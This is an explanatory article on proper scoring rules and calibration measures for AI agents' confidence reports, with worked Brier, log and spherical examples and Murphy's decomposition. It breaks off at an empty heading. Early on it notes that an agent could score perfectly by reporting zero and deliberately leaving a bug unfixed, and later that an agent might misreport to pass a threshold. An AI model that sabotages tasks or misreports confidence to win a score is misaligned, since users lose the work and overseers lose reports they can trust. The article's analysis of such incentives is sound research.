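# Proper scoring rules for AI agents' confidence reports, including abstention and deferral

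## What is being scored when an AI agent reports its confidence?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in steps by running commands, editing files or calling other software, and reading the results. A programmer might ask an agent how likely it is to fix a bug so that the code passes its tests, and the agent might answer 80%. The agent then edits the code, and the tests pass or fail. A scoring rule takes the stated 80% and the test result and produces a number that measures how good the estimate was.

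An agent's *confidence report*, r, is the probability it gives, between 0 and 1, that its answer is correct or its task will succeed. One complete attempt at the task is an *episode*, and its *outcome*, y, is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A *scoring rule* assigns a number to the report once the outcome is known. The best-known rule is the *Brier loss*, the squared difference (r − y)². A report of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.04 if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Lower is better, and the average loss over many episodes is the *Brier score*. Some papers reverse the sign. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewards an agent with 1 − (r − y)², which is equivalent except that higher is better. The Brier loss is *strictly proper*, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the report equals the true probability of success, p.

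### Forecasts and self-reports

Proper scoring rules developed around weather forecasting. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect whether it rains, a coding agent can affect the outcome it predicts, such as whether the tests pass.

Even a system that only makes forecasts can sometimes change the outcomes it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses "oracle AI", a proposed kind of system that makes forecasts about the world and pursues no goals of its own. People may still act on its forecasts. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this effect as a function φ, where a prediction r produces a new true probability φ(r), and shows that strictly proper rules can then reward an expert for manipulating the world.

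An agent that reports confidence in its own work can directly influence the outcome it is scored on. Suppose an agent asked to fix a bug would pass the tests 60% of the time if it tried. An honest report of 0.6 has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If the agent instead reports 0 and leaves the file untouched, so the tests fail, its loss is 0, the best possible score. The score measures only the match between report and outcome, so anyone who wants the bug fixed has to reward that separately. The agent has no reason to fail deliberately in an evaluation where the score has no consequences, but the incentive starts to matter once a developer trains the model on the score.

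Confidence reports also differ in what they are about. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) distinguishes "Is this answer correct?", which is about the world even when the model wrote the answer, from "Will I answer this correctly?", which is about the model. A model could do well on the second question by learning how hard questions are in general, so it is hard to tell whether it is assessing itself. As a partial check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of roughly equal ability with different training data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

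*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies the second question to agents as "the probability that I succeed". The "I" is a little loose, because one copy of a model writes the code and another copy gives the estimate. It is looser still in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), where a separate model reads the finished record of the agent's work. The scoring arithmetic is the same in all these cases, but a good score for an outside reader is not evidence that the agent knows its own limits.

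### The true probability of a single task

If an agent reports an 80% chance that the tests will pass and they fail, that one failure doesn't show the report was wrong. An agent whose real chance is 80% fails one time in five, and the failure is also consistent with a chance of 60% or 10%. A single outcome can refute only a report of exactly 0 or exactly 1. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 shows up over many predictions, since about 60 of 100 such events should happen in the first case and about 90 in the second.

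Kaddour and colleagues open with a failed bug fix that four copies of a model had given a 72%, 78%, 92% and 85% chance of success. One such failure doesn't establish overconfidence, since things with an 85% chance do sometimes fail. The evidence comes from averages over 100 tasks: after reviewing the finished code, GPT-5.2-Codex reported an average confidence of 73%, but only 35% of the attempts succeeded.

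Unlike the weather, an agent can be run again. An experimenter can restore the files, start the same agent on the same bug 32 times, and use the share of successes to estimate p. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) requires that the input, the prompt and the test of correctness stay fixed, and that every run start with no trace of earlier runs in its context. The chance of success per run is then a stable property of the task. It can lie between 0 and 1 even when experimenters try to remove the randomness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times and, where the model allowed it, set the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words) to zero. Agents still often solved a task on one run and failed it on another.

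In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of solving command-line tasks from the task description alone, and ran each model 32 times per task. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 both reported 88%. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of the 32 runs, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Averaged over those runs, the Brier loss is about 0.16 for GLM-5.2 and 0.77 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had been run only once, there would have been nearly a one in five chance that both failed and received the same loss.

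Thirty-two runs also leave the true success rate somewhat uncertain. An agent with a true rate of 88% would get 26 or fewer successes about 18% of the time, so GLM-5.2's report is consistent with its results. An agent with a true rate of 9% would still fail all 32 runs about 5% of the time.

The true probability p is the rate at which the agent would succeed across all cases that look the same *given the information it has*, not just across reruns of one task. From the description alone, Qwen3.5-9B may have had no way to tell this task from others that it can solve. If it solved 88% of the tasks that looked like this one, 88% was a fair report, even though it had no real chance of solving this one. The benchmark average is better evidence that Qwen3.5-9B is overconfident. Across the 89 tasks, its mean report exceeded its mean success rate by 41 percentage points, compared with 15 for GLM-5.2.

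Deciding which cases "look the same" is an old difficulty called the *reference class problem*. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses the example of a woman called Alice and her chance of dying within a year. Grouping her with others by age and blood pressure gives one probability, and adding her job or weight gives a different one, but only one outcome will ever be observed for Alice. The paper also describes two worlds that could not be distinguished using any rainfall record. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days.

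For agents, rerunning tasks can partly settle the parallel case. Suppose one agent fixes each bug with probability 0.8, while another always fixes four bugs in five and never fixes the fifth. With one run per bug, their records look alike, but reruns quickly distinguish them. A report of 80% on every bug is calibrated for both agents, in the sense that reports match frequencies. But for the second agent, someone who could recognize in advance the bugs it never fixes would report 0 on those and 1 on the rest, and would also be right. *On Individual Risk* (2014) concludes more generally that a forecast's validity is relative to the information it takes into account, and that forecasts can be tested only "in the large".

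### Ways to obtain the number

The simplest way to get an agent's confidence is to ask for it in words. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its own answer and gives a number from 0 to 100, which the experimenters divide by 100. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) applies this to whole episodes. A model guesses Yes or No on whether a customer-service agent succeeded, then gives the probability that its guess is right, so a "No" at 0.9 becomes a confidence of 0.1 in success. Asking works with any model that produces text, but the numbers tend to be high and round, as Lin, Lan and colleagues note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

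Another source is the model's token probabilities. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some providers let users see these probabilities. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) combines them into a geometric mean, exp((1/m) Σ ln ℓᵢ), where m is the number of tokens in the answer and ℓᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given everything before it. This mean measures confidence in one wording of an answer. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer, so a model that splits its probability between them appears less confident in that answer than it is.

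Kadavath and colleagues avoid much of that with a measure they call P(True). They show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as its confidence.

The last common method measures confidence by how often sampled answers agree, so if 7 of 10 match, the confidence is 0.7. This needs no access to the model's internals, but a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1. For agents, the method can also take a lot of compute, since each sample may be a whole episode. Matches are harder to define too, because, as Lin and colleagues observe, two different database queries can return the same result.

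These methods of obtaining a confidence number give different results on the same questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three of them on an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, using 50 hard science questions. Agreement tracked correctness best (a rank correlation of 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was best for choosing which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, these differences could be noise. On competition mathematics, stated confidence was nearly useless because the experimenters could extract a number in only 3 of 50 cases, and those numbers were all around 0.92. A scoring rule accepts any number between 0 and 1, however it was obtained, so the score depends on both the agent and the method of asking.

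### Fixing the event, the grader and the moment

An agent could honestly give different probabilities for passing the tests and for fixing the bug, and passing the tests is the more definite of the two. King and colleagues found it important to define success exactly before asking for a confidence. For coding, they count an attempt as successful only if the agent implements everything the bug report states or implies and breaks nothing that worked before. Clean, well-documented code could be a further condition, depending on the user, but the agent's confidence and the grade must refer to the same conditions.

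The event also includes the resources the agent may use. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ask for the chance of success within a budget of 70 tool calls. The number of attempts matters even more. In experiments by Suvarna and colleagues, a small model called Tmax-9B solved 55% of one set of tasks with one attempt at each, and 84% when a success in any of 32 attempts counted.

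A grader then has to decide what y is. The grader may be a test suite, a person or another model, and its mistakes affect the agent's score. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the agents' calibration improved noticeably. An agent that solves a task and reports 0.95 receives a Brier loss of 0.90 if a faulty answer key marks its solution wrong.

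What an agent knows depends on when it reports, and so does the probability p that it is estimating. Kaddour and colleagues asked one copy of a model about a task in the web browser qutebrowser before anyone had written code. It answered 45%, and named as the main risk an exact setting name that it had no way to look up. A second copy saw the finished patch, found the logic sound and answered 82%, but the patch failed. In all three models tested, reports from before the attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, even though the reviews drew on more information. The samples were too small to be sure of the difference.

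An agent can also report its confidence at every step. Hathidara has the agent give the probability, each time, that the whole episode will succeed given the history so far. These reports all share one outcome, which creates additional scoring problems.

### Abstention and deferral

An agent that expects to fail may do better by *abstaining*, which means declining to answer or act, with nobody else taking over. Barkan and colleagues offered models coding contracts that paid $1 for success, charged $1 for failure, and paid nothing if the model declined. If the probability of success is p, accepting earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, which is better than declining when p is above one half. This break-even probability is the *threshold*, t, and a larger penalty for failure would raise it.

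*Deferral* means handing the decision to a person or another system, so whether to defer also depends on the other party's success rate. Suppose the coding agent's report of 80% is accurate. Under the contract terms above, it should go ahead rather than abstain. But if a colleague is free to take over at no extra cost, the agent, with the same 80% confidence, should hand the bug over if the colleague would fix 95% of such bugs and keep it if the colleague would fix only 60%.

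*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) also distinguishes research on deferral from research on abstention by what happens after the system declines a case, since deferral research usually models how well the human expert performs. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide when a company can put an agent to work, treats human review as part of the system being tested, because the share of cases an agent hands off doesn't show how those cases turn out.

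Papers use the term "abstention" differently, however. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) defines "informed abstention" as a pause before an action that the agent cannot yet justify. The pause may lead to a clarifying question, a further check or a handoff. The handoff would be deferral in the terms above, so abstention rates from two papers may measure different things.

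## What makes a scoring rule proper, and how do the common rules differ?

Many plausible formulas lack the strict propriety of the Brier loss. To state the property exactly, write L(r, y) for the loss of report r when the outcome is y. If the true probability is p, the expected loss is

p · L(r, 1) + (1 − p) · L(r, 0).

A rule is *proper* if, for every p, reporting r = p minimizes expected loss. It is *strictly proper* if r = p is the only report that does so.

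The word "strictly" matters because some useless rules meet the weaker definition. Border notes in *Convexity and incentive design* that a constant score is proper, since an honest report scores as well as any other. Plain accuracy has a similar weakness. Suppose the loss is 1 when the agent reports more than 50% and fails, or less than 50% and succeeds, and 0 when the report is on the right side of 50%. With p = 0.7, every report above 50% has an expected loss of 0.3, so reporting 51% or 100% does as well as reporting an honest 70%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, classify this zero-one rule as proper but not strictly proper.

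Both definitions assume that the reporter cares only about its average loss. Suppose an agent instead passes a test if its Brier loss on a single task is below 0.05. If its probability of success is p = 0.7, an honest report can't pass, because its loss is 0.09 even when the agent succeeds. A report of 0.8 passes whenever the agent succeeds. The Brier loss is still strictly proper, but the agent is now trying to pass the test instead of minimizing its average loss.

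### Why honesty minimizes the Brier loss

The agent succeeds with probability p and receives a loss of (1 − r)², or fails with probability 1 − p and receives r². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain r, so the report can't reduce it. It reflects how unpredictable the outcome is given what the agent knows, and ranges from 0, when success or failure is certain, to 0.25 at even odds. The term (r − p)² is the *penalty for misreporting*. It is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so no other report does as well as the honest one.

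Absolute error, |r − y|, isn't proper. Its expected value is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r, which is linear in r. When p is above one half, the expected error falls as r rises, so the best report is 1. With p = 0.7, the honest report has an average absolute error of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an average of 0.30. Under the Brier loss, the same two reports average 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest report does better. Ranking agents by absolute error would therefore favor those that round every probability to 1 or 0.

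With two possible outcomes, absolute error is equivalent to the *linear score*, which rewards a forecaster with the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery point out that it is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about weather forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system" by choosing the forecast that would score well instead of predicting the weather. Brier wrote that, under the new score, a forecaster who gave only probabilities of zero or one without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". Brier's formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, so with two outcomes it is twice (r − y)² and runs from 0 to 2. Brier's ten sample rain forecasts score 0.19 on that scale, or 0.095 on the scale used here.

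### The log and spherical rules

The *log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the report gave to what happened:

−ln r if the agent succeeds, −ln(1 − r) if it fails.

Border credits I. J. Good with proving in 1952 that the logarithmic rule is strictly proper. The expected log loss has slope (r − p) / (r(1 − r)) in r, which is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it, so the loss is lowest only at r = p.

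The *spherical rule* originated in psychology in the 1960s, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Written as a loss that is 0 for a perfect report, it is

The spherical score, written as a loss, is 1 − r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) if the agent succeeds and 1 − (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²) if it fails, where r is the agent's reported probability of success.

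Without the square root, this would be the linear score, which is improper. Geometry shows why the square root makes the rule proper. The report r corresponds to an arrow from the origin to the point (r, 1 − r), and the true probability p to an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p). The square root is the length of the report's arrow, and dividing by it makes the expected reward equal to the length of the true arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two. The agent can't change the true arrow, so it maximizes its expected reward by making the angle zero, which requires r = p.

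The three rules treat confident failures very differently:

| Report before a failure | Brier loss | Log loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 1 |

An agent that reports 99% confidence claims to fail a tenth as often as one that reports 90%. If both fail, the first agent's Brier loss is only 0.17 higher, but its log loss is twice as high, at 4.61 instead of 2.30. The log loss for a failure rises by another 2.30 each time the claimed chance of failure shrinks by a factor of ten.

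This matters most for agents that rarely fail. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time but reports 99.9% confidence, it fails ten times as often as it claims. Its expected Brier loss is less than 1% higher than if it had reported 99%, while its expected log loss is 25% higher. An evaluator who looks only at the Brier score could easily miss this overconfidence, even when the failures are as serious as deleted databases.

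Because the log score's penalty is unbounded, a single failure after a report of 100% makes the average log loss infinite, whatever the agent did in every other episode. Agents asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 do sometimes answer 100. Evaluators can avoid an infinite loss by treating every report above some limit as equal to the limit, but the penalty for a failure at 100% then depends on the limit they choose. It is 4.61 if the limit is 99% and 9.21 if it is 99.99%. The rule also stops being strictly proper, since all reports above the limit score the same.

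Grading mistakes cause a similar problem. If a faulty test rejects a correct fix that the agent was 99.9% sure of, the agent receives a log loss of 6.91, and a few such cases can dominate its average. The Brier loss for a single mistake is at most 1, so a bounded rule like this is safer on a benchmark with as many errors as the airline tasks in τ-bench.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

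The Brier, log and spherical rules all come from the same construction, as does every other proper rule. The construction is easiest to follow with rewards, where higher is better, so in this subsection the reward is the negative of the loss.

For a fixed report r, the expected reward is p times the reward for success plus (1 − p) times the reward for failure, where p is the true probability of success. Plotted against p, this is a straight line. Under the Brier rule, the line for r = 0.9 runs from −0.81 at p = 0 to −0.01 at p = 1. Each report has its own line, and if the rule is proper, the highest line at any p is the one for the honest report, r = p. Its height there is G(p). Because the curve G follows the highest of many straight lines, it is *convex*, meaning that it bends upward like a bowl. Each report's line touches the curve at p = r and never rises above it, so the line is a tangent.

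The construction also works in reverse. Draw any convex curve G between 0 and 1, draw its tangent at r, and read off the height of the tangent at the two ends. The height at p = 1 is the reward for success and the height at p = 0 is the reward for failure. With G′(r) for the slope of the curve at r, these are

G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) for success, and G(r) − rG′(r) for failure.

The resulting rule is proper because a convex curve never falls below its tangents. At any p, the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent drawn at r is the average amount the agent loses by reporting r instead of p. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, and the rule is strictly proper. The zero-one rule's curve consists of two straight pieces that meet at p = 0.5, so reports of 51% and 100% score the same.

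For the Brier rule the curve is G(p) = −p(1 − p), a bowl that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. Its slope at r is 2r − 1, so the tangent at r ends at −(1 − r)² on the right and −r² on the left, which are the two Brier losses with their signs reversed. The gap works out to (r − p)². For a report of 0.9:

| True probability p | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve (expected reward if honest) | 0 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0 |
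| Tangent (expected reward for reporting 0.9) | −0.81 | −0.57 | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Gap (cost of misreporting) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |

The same picture shows why absolute error is improper. An honest agent's expected reward is −2p(1 − p), which is convex, but the lines for the individual reports cross this curve instead of being tangent to it. The line for a report of 1 rises from −1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1. At p = 0.7 it is at −0.30, above the curve's −0.42, so the agent gains by reporting 1 instead of 0.7. Replacing those lines with the curve's tangents gives a proper rule whose loss is twice the Brier loss.

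The log rule's curve is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Its gap is p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The spherical rule's curve is √(p² + (1 − p)²) − 1.

John McCarthy published a version of the general result in 1956, without a proof according to Border. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalized it using convex analysis. L. J. Savage treated the case of finitely many outcomes in the same year, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous theorem for outcomes of any kind. McCarthy (1981) recalled that Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper that affected only the case of two possible outcomes, and that he himself had lost interest before understanding it. Confidence reports fall under that case, which Gneiting and Raftery cover with the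 pair of formulas above.

McCarthy's original problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he would report his actual probabilities and also run the experiments the payer would want. Both incentives depend on the convexity of the expected score under honest reporting, as a function of the probability. Suppose a coding agent thinks it has a 50% chance of fixing a bug, and that reading one more file would move this to either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. If it reports honestly, reading the file lowers its expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.09 and its expected log loss from 0.69 to 0.33. Under any strictly proper rule, information that could change the probability improves the expected score. The shape of the expected-score curve determines the size of the improvement, and so how much effort the information is worth to an agent trying to score well.

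### Arguments for one rule over another

Since all strictly proper rules reward honesty, choosing among them means deciding which errors to penalize most. An agent that believes p but reports a nearby value r lowers its expected score by about ½G″(p)(r − p)², where G″(p) is the curvature of the expected-score curve G at p. For the Brier rule, G″ is 2 everywhere. For the log rule, G″ = 1/(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1. Compared with an equal small error at p = 0.5, an error at p = 0.99 therefore receives the same penalty under the Brier rule, about 25 times the penalty under the log rule, and a little over a third of the penalty under the spherical rule. A proper rule is also a weighted average over decision thresholds, and G″ shows how much weight each threshold receives.

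Under the Brier loss, the penalty for misreporting stays the same when the report and the true probability trade places. An agent that reports 0.99 when its true probability is 0.9 raises its expected loss by 0.0081, and so does an agent that reports 0.9 when its true probability is 0.99. Under the log loss, the increase is 0.144 for the overconfident agent and 0.071 for the underconfident one. Gneiting and Raftery describe Savage's result that, for two outcomes, any penalty with this symmetry must be proportional to (r − p)², as the Brier penalty is, where r is the report and p is the true probability. Whether the symmetry is an advantage depends on the use. Someone deciding whether to let an agent edit a live database may well want a larger penalty for overconfidence.

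The best-known argument for the log rule is *locality*, the principle that a score should depend only on the probability assigned to what actually happened. The Brier score lacks this property when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose an agent predicts whether its patch will pass all the tests, some of them or none. One report gives these outcomes 61%, 39% and 0%, another gives 60%, 20% and 20%, and the patch passes all the tests. The first report has the lower log loss because it assigned more probability to the actual result. But it has the worse Brier score, 0.30 against 0.24 when squared errors are summed over the three outcomes, only because the second report spread its mistaken probability more evenly.

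Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, calls results of this kind "unfortunate" and argues that the log score should always be part of an evaluation. Du adds that log scores have a direct meaning, since doubling the probability given to the outcome improves a base-2 score by exactly one bit. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, note that the log score is essentially the only proper rule for continuous quantities that uses just the forecast's density at the observed value. Border sets the equivalent result for three or more discrete outcomes as an exercise. Gneiting and Raftery regard the principle of scoring only that value as open to debate, since atmospheric scientists often want to give credit for near misses, such as a temperature forecast that is one degree off rather than ten.

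Locality doesn't help in choosing a rule for a confidence report, because every rule is local when there are only two outcomes. A report that gives probability q to the actual outcome must give 1 − q to the other, so q determines the whole report. The Brier loss is then (1 − q)², and the spherical loss is also a function of q alone. Both fall as q rises, so the report that gave more probability to the actual outcome always gets the better score. An evaluator may still prefer the log loss because of how it treats confident failures or because it can be read in bits.

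A developer who knows exactly which decision the report will inform can build a scoring rule from that decision. The rule picks the action that would be best if the report were true and scores the report by how that action turns out. Parry and colleagues show that a rule built this way is always proper. In the $1 coding contracts of Barkan and colleagues, any report above one half means accepting the contract. Reports of 55% and 95% then earn the same money, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. It measures the reports' value for this contract and would be of little help to someone whose failures cost $10.

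### When proper rules disagree

Under any strictly proper rule, an agent that always reports the true probability beats every other in expectation. Real agents are all imperfect to some degree, and proper rules can rank imperfect agents in different orders. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks, on which the true probability of success is 90%, and each succeeds nine times. One reports 99% every time and the other reports 80%. Their average losses, with those of an honest agent for comparison, are:

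| Report on every task | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.099 |
| 80% | 0.100 | 0.362 | 0.103 |
| 90% (honest) | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.094 |

When the true success rate is 90%, the agent that reports 99% scores better than the one that reports 80% under the Brier and spherical rules, but much worse under the log rule. More data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the comparison already uses the true rate. Du gives an example with a continuous quantity whose true distribution is a bell curve. One forecast is too wide and the other is too narrow by the same factor. The wide forecast scores better under the log and quadratic rules, while the two tie under the spherical rule.

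Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that such disagreements are unavoidable and that evaluators have to choose a rule that suits the application. That choice is more credible if the evaluator makes it before seeing the results, since otherwise a developer could pick whichever proper rule ranks its own agent first. Publishing the individual losses also helps. In the example, the agent that reports 99% gets 4.61 of its total log loss of 4.70 over ten tasks from its one failure.

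## How does the Brier score relate to calibration?

A Brier score of 0.20 could come from an agent that knows which tasks are hard but overstates its confidence on all of them. It could also come from an agent whose confidence is right on average but varies too little from task to task. Telling these cases apart requires an exact definition of calibration. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, define a predictor as calibrated if the expected outcome, given the report, equals the report:

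E[y | r] = r, for every value r that the agent reports.

If an agent is calibrated, 70% of the tasks it gives 70% succeed, and likewise for every other value it reports. This is a stronger condition than the average report matching the overall success rate, which *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) calls "global balance". An agent could meet global balance while reporting 30% on tasks it nearly always solves and 90% on tasks it usually fails.

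### Murphy's decomposition

Suppose three agents attempt the same 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each agent solves 45 of the easy tasks and 15 of the hard ones, so the base rate p̄ is 0.6. Agent A reports 0.6 on every task. Agent B reports 0.9 on the easy tasks and 0.3 on the hard ones. Agent C reports 1.0 on the easy tasks and 0.6 on the hard ones.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score is the sum of three parts:

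Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + p̄(1 − p̄).

To compute them, put all tasks with the same report into one group. If group k contains n_k of the N tasks, has report r_k and has success rate f_k, then

miscalibration = Σ (n_k/N)(r_k − f_k)², and resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − p̄)².

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between what the agent reported and how often it succeeded. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the success rates of the groups lie from the base rate. It is zero only if every group has the same success rate. The last term is the score an agent would get by always reporting the base rate. It doesn't depend on the reports, which complicates comparisons between agents with different success rates.

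The formula follows from the expected Brier loss, (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The same algebra applies within each group, with the observed rate f_k in place of p, so the group's average loss is (r_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k). Averaged over the groups, the first term is the miscalibration, and the second is p̄(1 − p̄) minus the resolution, which is the variance of the group success rates.

Agent C's squared gaps are (1.0 − 0.9)² = 0.01 on the easy tasks and (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09 on the hard ones, which average to 0.05. The success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 are each 0.3 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09.

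| Agent | Report on easy / hard tasks | Miscalibration | Resolution | p̄(1 − p̄) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's reports wouldn't help someone with time to check only half the tasks by hand choose which half. B gives its low reports on 50 tasks that contain 35 of the 40 failures. C gives its lower reports on the same 50 tasks, which is why it scores better than A despite being overconfident.

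Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the parts are also differences between scores. Replacing each of C's reports with the success rate of its group gives B's reports, and the improvement, 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, is C's miscalibration. These corrected reports beat the base rate by 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09, which is C's resolution.

The same subtraction works for other strictly proper scores, because Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that they all split into parts of this kind. Under the log loss, A scores 0.673 and B scores 0.468, so B's resolution is 0.205. C's log loss is infinite because it reported 100% on five tasks that failed, and its entire excess over B's loss counts as miscalibration.

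Murphy's formula uses only the confidence reports and the outcomes, so it can't show what an agent knew but left out of its reports. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the score differently, by comparing the reports with the best probabilities that the available information would support. If difficulty was the only information available about each task, A's score of 0.24 consists of 0.09 from ignoring difficulty and 0.15 from remaining uncertainty, while B's score of 0.15 comes entirely from remaining uncertainty. But if the bug reports also contained clues about which easy tasks would fail, part of B's 0.15 would come from ignoring those clues.

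Real confidence reports can resemble agent A's. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested a small model with 2 billion parameters, mostly on questions about a given passage, and it answered about 81% of them correctly. The model's stated confidence had a miscalibration of only 0.006, but its resolution was also low, at 0.012. They also trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the model's activations. Its miscalibration was much worse, at 0.07, but its resolution was about five times as high, at 0.064. Despite these differences, the Brier scores were nearly equal, at 0.15 for the stated confidence and 0.16 for both the classifier and a constant report of the base rate.

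### Expected calibration error

Research on language models usually measures calibration with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It is the average absolute gap between reports and success rates:

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |r_k − f_k|.

Agents A and B both have an ECE of 0, while C's is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20 (equal to its Brier score by coincidence). ECE does not measure resolution, so an agent that reports the base rate on every task gets a perfect score of 0. A developer who compared A and B by ECE alone would have no reason to prefer B.

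The same weakness makes improvements in ECE hard to interpret. Hathidara trained an agent to predict the outcome of its episodes in a text-based household game, using four variants of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7% of the scored steps belonged to successful episodes, so an agent that always reported 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054. Hathidara attributes much of both improvements to the agent learning the base rate, and uses other measures to argue that it also learned real foresight.

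On a finite set of tasks, an agent that always reports the base rate can get a better ECE than an honest agent. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which each task has its own true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest agent never reports the same number twice, so each group contains one task, and its success rate of 0 or 1 differs from the report by at least 1/3. The honest agent's average ECE is about 0.48. An agent that always reports 0.5 gets about 0.04 on 100 tasks. An agent that always reports 0.51 does almost as well, though it isn't calibrated.

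Researchers usually deal with this by sorting reports into *bins*, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and comparing the average report in each bin with the success rate there. The result depends on the choice of bins. An agent that reverses B's reports, giving 0.3 on the easy tasks and 0.9 on the hard ones, has an ECE of 0.6 if the two values fall in separate bins, but an ECE of 0 if all reports share one bin, because its average report equals the base rate.

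The effect is smaller in practice but still large enough to matter in a close comparison. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the model's reports were at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin boundary could shift many answers into a different bin. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) sets the number of bins from the data, adding bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. This reduces the distortion from arbitrary bins, but an agent that always reports the base rate still does well.

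Without bins, tiny changes in the reports can change ECE greatly. If agent A added a different small amount to each of its 100 reports, so that they ran from 0.6001 to 0.6100, every task would form its own group and A's ECE would jump from 0 to about 0.48, while its Brier score would barely change.

### Calibration measures that don't reward misreporting

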